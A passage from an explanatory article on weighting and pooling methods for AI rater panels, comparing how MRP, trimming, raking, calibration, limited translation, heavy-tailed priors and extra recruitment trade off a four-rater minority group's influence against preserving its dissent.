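The reply is that pooling lets outsiders represent the group, so a chart that labels the pooled estimate "older Asian raters" would mostly show what other people think. The group also has so few raters because the project failed to recruit more, and under MRP it loses most of its influence as a result.

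Four people can also be good evidence on some questions, such as whether a phrase is a slur in their community, because nearly every member will know. The pooling formula allows for this in principle. If 95% of the group would give the same answer, the variance of an answer is about 0.05 instead of 0.25, and the pooling factor for four raters rises from 0.14 to 0.46. But standard models assume the same variance in every group, and four matching answers alone cannot show that the rest of the group would agree.

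Much of the disagreement about pooling is over whether ratings are votes or evidence. People who see ratings as a form of political participation object to pooling for the same reason an electoral official would never adjust one constituency's count because neighbouring constituencies voted differently. If ratings are evidence about the millions of people who were never asked, ignoring what similar groups think wastes information.

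The second view fits most current projects better, because their raters are a convenience sample and no one appointed them as representatives. This view justifies pooling a group's answers to estimate a population average. To publish the pooled figure as the group's own opinion, or count it as the group's consent, a project would also need to report how many raters the figure is based on and the range of values consistent with their answers.

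## Other ways to limit influence and lose less of a minority's view

Partial pooling is one way to stop four people from moving a result too far. An analyst can also cap the weights, improve the prediction that pooling moves the group's estimate toward, or limit how far pooling moves it. Or a project can recruit more people from the group.

As before, 80% of the small group and 50% of everyone else prefer answer A, so the group's real difference raises the population figure by 1.2 points.

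### What four answers can contribute

Other methods besides MRP also lose dissent when they limit leverage. Under any method that gives the four raters fixed weights, the part of the group's contribution that survives is 1.2 times one rater's leverage, unless other people's answers also reflect the group's view. If a rater's leverage depends on how the others voted, the same relation holds for its average over the other three raters' possible votes and over true preferences between 50% and 80%. So no method that uses only those four answers can preserve more of the group's view without giving its raters more leverage on average. To do that, the analyst needs either more raters or other evidence about what the group thinks.

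### Trimming, merging and raking

Trimming caps the weights. A cap at five times the average cuts each small-group rater's weight from 10 to 5, which halves the rater's leverage to 0.5 points and the group's contribution to 0.6. Rescaling the weights to restore their average of 1 raises both figures by about 2%. A cap at 2.5 times the average would give almost the same population estimate as MRP.

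The two methods differ in larger panels. With 10,000 raters in the same proportions, the small group would have 40 members, each still with a raw weight of 10. Trimming depends only on the size of the weight, so the cap of 5 would still remove half of the group's contribution, although 40 people are much better evidence than four. MRP would give each member an equivalent weight of 7.0 and keep 70% of the contribution, because partial pooling also depends on the number of raters in the group.

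Merging combines the small group with a larger one before weighting. The merged group has 253 raters and 28% of the population, so each rater has a leverage of 0.11 points. If the larger group is evenly split, only 0.13 points of the small group's contribution remain. If the larger group also prefers A by 80% to 20%, the merged estimate is right for both groups. An analyst who merges two groups is therefore predicting that they agree, and usually has to choose the larger group without knowing whether they do.

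The effect of raking depends on how the small group is defined. If it is a category of its own, such as a religion, raking matches its 4% population share and its raters keep their weight of 10. If it is a combination of attributes, raking may leave it badly under-represented. Suppose the small group is older Asian people, and the large groups are older White people, younger Asian people and two groups of younger White people. Raking on age and ethnicity gives older Asian people only 0.5% of the total weight. It still matches the age and ethnicity totals because it gives older White people and younger Asian people 27.5% each instead of 24%. An older Asian rater has 0.14 points of leverage, and 0.16 points of the group's contribution remain.

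### Multilevel calibration weighting

An analyst can also aim for a result between raking and raw weighting on every combination. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2023), in *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*, propose weights that match each attribute's total exactly and the combinations only approximately. In simplified form, their method finds the non-negative weights that minimise

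$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{\text{combinations}} (\text{weighted share} - \text{population share})^2 \;+\; \sum_i (w_i - 1)^2$$

while keeping the attribute totals exact. The first sum penalises combinations with the wrong share, and the second penalises uneven weights. A very large κ gives raking, and as κ approaches zero the weights approach raw weighting on all combinations.

In the example, raking leaves older Asian people about 3.5 percentage points short of their population share. Closing half that gap would give each of the four raters 0.57 points of leverage and preserve 0.68 points of their group's contribution. For their main analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues chose a κ that achieved 95% of the possible improvement in balance. Closing 95% of the gap here would bring each rater's leverage back up to 0.96 points, which would leave almost no protection against one unusual rater.

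The method is closely related to MRP. Without the ban on negative weights, it gives the same estimate as a multilevel regression that pools the interactions but not the separate attribute effects. The ban prevents a vote for A from making A less likely to win. The weights don't depend on anyone's answers, so the same weights can be used for every question, and hostile raters cannot loosen the smoothing by voting together. But the weights also cannot adapt when groups differ more on one question than on another.

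An optional second step uses a model of the answers to correct for the remaining imbalance. Let $c_j$ be group *j*'s share of the total weight and $\hat\theta_j$ the model's estimate for the group. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j c_j\,\bar y_j + \sum_j (P_j - c_j)\,\hat\theta_j$$

When the weights give a group less than its population share, the model's estimate makes up the difference. If the weights close half the gap and the model is the same MRP model as before, this correction raises the group's surviving contribution from 0.68 to 0.77 points and each rater's leverage from 0.57 to 0.64.

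Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the method on a Pew Research Center poll of 2,062 people from October 2016, where ordinary weighting might miss White voters without a college education in particular regions. They used a post-election survey of 44,909 people as the target. Eight attributes produced 12,347 combinations, and those with at least one poll respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

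| | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Weighting on merged groups | 1,482 |
| Raking | 1,431 |
| Multilevel calibration | 1,099 |

Multilevel calibration matched two-way combinations much better than the other methods, but it needed more large weights. When the researchers used the national poll to estimate each state's Republican vote, balancing the combinations reduced bias and typical error compared with raking. The model correction helped a good deal after raking but only slightly after multilevel calibration. The corrected estimates still somewhat understated the Republican vote in most states.

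These results favour the method when the main danger is bias from neglecting a combination of demographic traits. They are less relevant to a group of four raters, because the larger weights would again give each rater too much influence.

### Better predictions for the small group

The bias from pooling depends on how far the prediction is from the group's true preference, so a better prediction reduces the bias without giving the four raters more influence.

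Suppose earlier surveys lead the analyst to predict that 70% of the small group will prefer A. With a pooling factor of 0.14, the group's estimate averages 71% instead of 55%, which preserves 0.86 points of its 1.2-point contribution. A rater's leverage falls to 0.14 points because the prediction no longer depends on this panel's answers. But if the group is evenly split, the same prediction produces an estimate of 67% and a false contribution of 0.7 points, because the estimate now depends mostly on the earlier surveys instead of the four raters.

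Interactions let the prediction use patterns shared by several groups. Ghitza and Gelman's deep interactions are the standard example, but the analyst has to choose which interactions to include. *Reevaluating machine learning for MRP* warns that leaving out an important one can make the estimates worse, so a fair test of MRP should include many that might matter.

Some models select interactions automatically. In *Sparse Multilevel Regression (and Poststratification (sMRP))*, Goplerud, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2018) consider every pair of attributes by default and set the effects of many pairs to zero. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* uses a prior that drops an interaction if either attribute has no effect by itself. According to *Survey Statistics*, this prior did better than independent priors in simulations when many groups were empty.

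Neither approach is likely to preserve the view of the group in the example. Four answers are rarely enough for a model to keep an effect that it would otherwise set to zero. The large groups are also evenly split, so age and ethnicity show almost no separate effect, and a prior that requires a separate effect before keeping a combined one would drop the combination that differs.

### Pooling toward neighbouring groups

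Ordinary MRP treats age bands as interchangeable. It pulls people over 75 toward the average of all ages, although people aged 65 to 74 are probably a better guide. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, replace the independent age effects with a random walk:

$$a_k \sim N(a_{k-1},\ \tau_{\text{age}}^2)$$

The model now centres the effect for each age band on the effect for the band below it, so the estimate for a band with few raters is pulled mainly towards the estimates for neighbouring bands.

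They tested this on simulated populations with 12 age bands, where opinion rose steadily with age, peaked in middle age or dipped in middle age. They varied the share of respondents aged 61 to 80 from 5% to 82%. When the sample had few older people, the random walk reduced the bias by a few percentage points across the age bands. When older people dominated a sample of 100, it reduced the bias for middle-aged people by close to 10 points. The population estimates hardly changed in most cases.

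Three limits of these findings matter for AI raters. The structured priors made no significant difference with three or six age bands, and many rater datasets, including HUMAINE, use only three bands. The improvement was also less consistent in samples of 100 with very few of the oldest people, the closest case to a tiny group at the end of the age range. Finally, the simulated opinions changed smoothly with age, as the prior assumes.

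Gao and colleagues also simulated 52 neighbouring areas of Massachusetts. Pooling estimates toward those of adjacent areas reduced bias when neighbours were similar and did no noticeable harm otherwise. Simpson, a co-author, cautions in *Multilevel structured (regression) and post-stratification* that the extra flexibility can make estimates noisier if the sample is small or the priors are poorly chosen. Unlike areas on a map, ethnic and religious groups have no natural order, so an analyst would have to decide which groups count as neighbours.

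### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed limited translation, a more direct protection for groups that differ. The analyst calculates the pooled estimate as usual, but if it is more than a chosen number of standard errors from the group's own mean, the analyst moves it back to that limit.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) illustrates the rule by using 18 baseball players' batting averages over their first 45 attempts in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, began at 0.400. Ordinary shrinkage predicted 0.290 for the rest of his season, but he hit 0.346. A limit of 0.68 standard errors gave a prediction of 0.351, and a looser limit gave 0.334.

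In theory, the tighter limit reduces the worst expected squared error for any one player from 4.6 times that of his own average to 1.5 times, while keeping 80% of the overall gain from shrinkage. But it applies equally to players who are exceptional and players who have been unlucky. Thurman Munson began at 0.178 and hit 0.316 over the rest of the season. Ordinary shrinkage predicted 0.244 for him, and the tighter limit lowered that to 0.218. Over all 18 players, total error was smaller with the looser limit than with ordinary shrinkage, and larger with the tighter one.

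The rule makes the most difference for groups of raters of intermediate size. The table assumes an observed mean of 80%, a pooling target of 50% and a limit of one standard error.

| Raters in the group | Standard error | Pooled estimate | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 54% | 55% |
| 25 | 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 50 | 7 | 70% | 73% |
| 249 | 3 | 77% | 77% |

Groups of 25 or 50 are also where pooling did the most harm relative to the raw mean, so the rule helps where a group has enough raters to show that it differs. With four raters, one standard error is so large that the limit barely matters at an average of 80%.

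Four raters cannot produce a mean of 80%, however. If three of them choose A, the limit has no effect and the estimate stays at 54%. If all four choose A, the limit raises the estimate from 58% to 75%. The limit applies 41% of the time when the group's true figure is 80%, but also 12.5% of the time when the group is evenly split. For a group whose true figure is 80%, the limit raises the average estimate from 55% to 62% and the group's average surviving contribution from 0.30 to 0.57 points.

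The rater whose vote makes the group unanimous has extra influence. That vote moves the result by 0.91 points, almost as much as under raw weighting, while a vote that leaves the group divided moves it by 0.25. One hostile rater among three sincere supporters of A could therefore change the result nearly as much as without pooling.

### Heavy-tailed priors and opting out

The normal model pulls every group of a given size toward the common mean by the same fraction, because it treats very large differences as almost impossible. A heavy-tailed prior makes them more plausible. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compares two such priors. With a double exponential prior, the movement toward the mean levels off as a group's distance from it grows, much as it does under limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, which has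 even heavier tails, the movement eventually shrinks toward zero, so a clear outlier stays almost where it was.

On the same baseball data, the double exponential prior predicted 0.304 for Clemente and the Cauchy prior 0.314, compared with 0.290 from the normal prior. The mean squared error over all players fell by 1% and 5%, respectively. Versions that also estimated the centre and spread with heavy-tailed priors reduced it by up to 7%. These are modest gains from a single set of 18 players, and the normal prior scored slightly better on two standard measures of model fit.

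A Cauchy prior with the same middle half as the normal prior would put the unanimous small group at 66% instead of 58% and keep about 0.43 points of the group's contribution. A rater's leverage would be 0.30 points in a divided group and 0.48 points when completing a unanimous vote.

With a mixture prior, the model pools a group less when there is strong evidence that it differs from the others. The analyst might assume that 90% of groups come from the usual distribution, with a spread of 10 points, and 10% from a wider one, with a spread of 30. Each group's answers change the probability that it belongs to the wider distribution. Four unanimous raters raise that probability from 10% to 16%, so their group's estimate rises only to 62%. Forty unanimous raters would raise the probability to 96%, and the model would hardly pool their group.

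Using a statistical test to decide whether a group opts out has the same difficulty. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) likens limited translation to "test-then-pool" methods, which combine two sources of data unless a test finds that they conflict. When everyone else is evenly split, an exact test of four unanimous answers against that split gives a p-value of 0.125, so a group of four could never opt out at the usual 5% threshold.

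*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) presents a related machine learning method that gives groups close to a shared centre the same estimate. It moves more distant groups toward the centre by a fixed amount, which limits the largest error for any group. For a group with four noisy answers, the limit would again have to be wide.

All these methods can work well for groups with dozens of raters. For a group of four, they mainly let the analyst choose a different compromise between giving each rater too much influence and losing the group's dissent. They also help a block of hostile raters, because its ratings look like those of a group whose views really differ.

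### Recruiting more people from the group

Recruiting more raters from a small group limits each one's influence without shrinking the group's contribution. Under raw weighting, a group needs $P_j/\ell$ raters to bring each one's leverage down to $\ell$. With sixteen raters in the small group, each rater's leverage would be 0.25 points, the same as under MRP with four, but the group would keep its full 1.2-point contribution. With forty, each rater's leverage would be 0.1 points, the average for a panel of a thousand.

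| Method | One rater's leverage (points) | Surviving contribution (of 1.2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weighting | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| No weighting | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Trimming at five times the average | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Merging with an evenly split large group | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Raking, when the group is a combination of attributes | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Multilevel calibration, half the gap closed | 0.57 | 0.68 |
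| Multilevel calibration, 95% of the gap closed | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| MRP (τ = 0.10) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| MRP with an outside prediction of 70% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| MRP with a mixture prior | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.36 |
| MRP with a Cauchy prior | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.43 |
| MRP with a one-standard-error limit | 0.25 to 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Raw weighting with 16 raters in the group | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Raw weighting with 40 raters in the group | 0.10 | 1.2 |

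Only the outside prediction and the extra raters preserve clearly more than 1.2 times the leverage. The prediction can be wrong, while extra raters provide new evidence about the group.

With 40 raters in the small group and 240 in each large one, the sample matches the population, and MRP also preserves the full 1.2 points. But MRP still pulls the small group's own estimate from 80% to about 70%, so a project that wants to publish that estimate might recruit many more raters from the group than its population share requires, and give each of them less weight in the overall result.

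Finding these people can be expensive. If 0.4% of a recruitment platform's users belong to the group, reaching 36 more of them means screening about 9,000 people. If 1% of the others falsely claim membership, about 90 false members will also pass the screening. The project would therefore need a way to check membership that does not depend on the screening question.

### Aiming the recruitment budget

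A project that can't afford more raters in every group has to decide where extra ones would help most. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes collecting more human ratings from demographic groups whose judgements a language model predicts badly. The language model first rates every text. A second model then uses an initial round of human ratings, chosen at random, to learn which groups the language model gets most wrong. After collecting more ratings from those groups, the method uses the human ratings to correct the language model's estimates, weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection.

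The test used existing ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with a budget of 200 human ratings per trial. The language model, GPT-5.2, performed worst for raters aged 50 and over.

| | Politeness, random | Politeness, targeted | Offensiveness, random | Offensiveness, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people aged 50+ | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error for people aged 50+ (points) | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
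| Average error over age groups (points) | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Targeting reduced the error for the oldest group in both tasks but increased the average error, by more than half in the offensiveness task. These results are averages over 20 trials, so the oldest group's small improvement in the offensiveness task may be due to chance. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help poorly predicted groups, not to improve overall accuracy.

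In simulations, targeting did better than random selection only when people rated at least 20% of the items, because the method needs enough human ratings to estimate where the errors are. It differed most from random selection when the small group made up less than 10% of the data and the language model's error rates were more than 20 percentage points apart.

A group with many raters can still be hard to predict if its members disagree among themselves, and the method also collects more ratings from such groups. In the offensiveness task, it reduced the average number of ratings from Black raters from 9.0 to 6.8. A project worried about leverage should therefore set a minimum number of different people for each group before using predicted errors to allocate the rest of the budget.

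Targeting also puts more of the work on people from groups that language models already represent badly. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend telling participants this and paying them accordingly.
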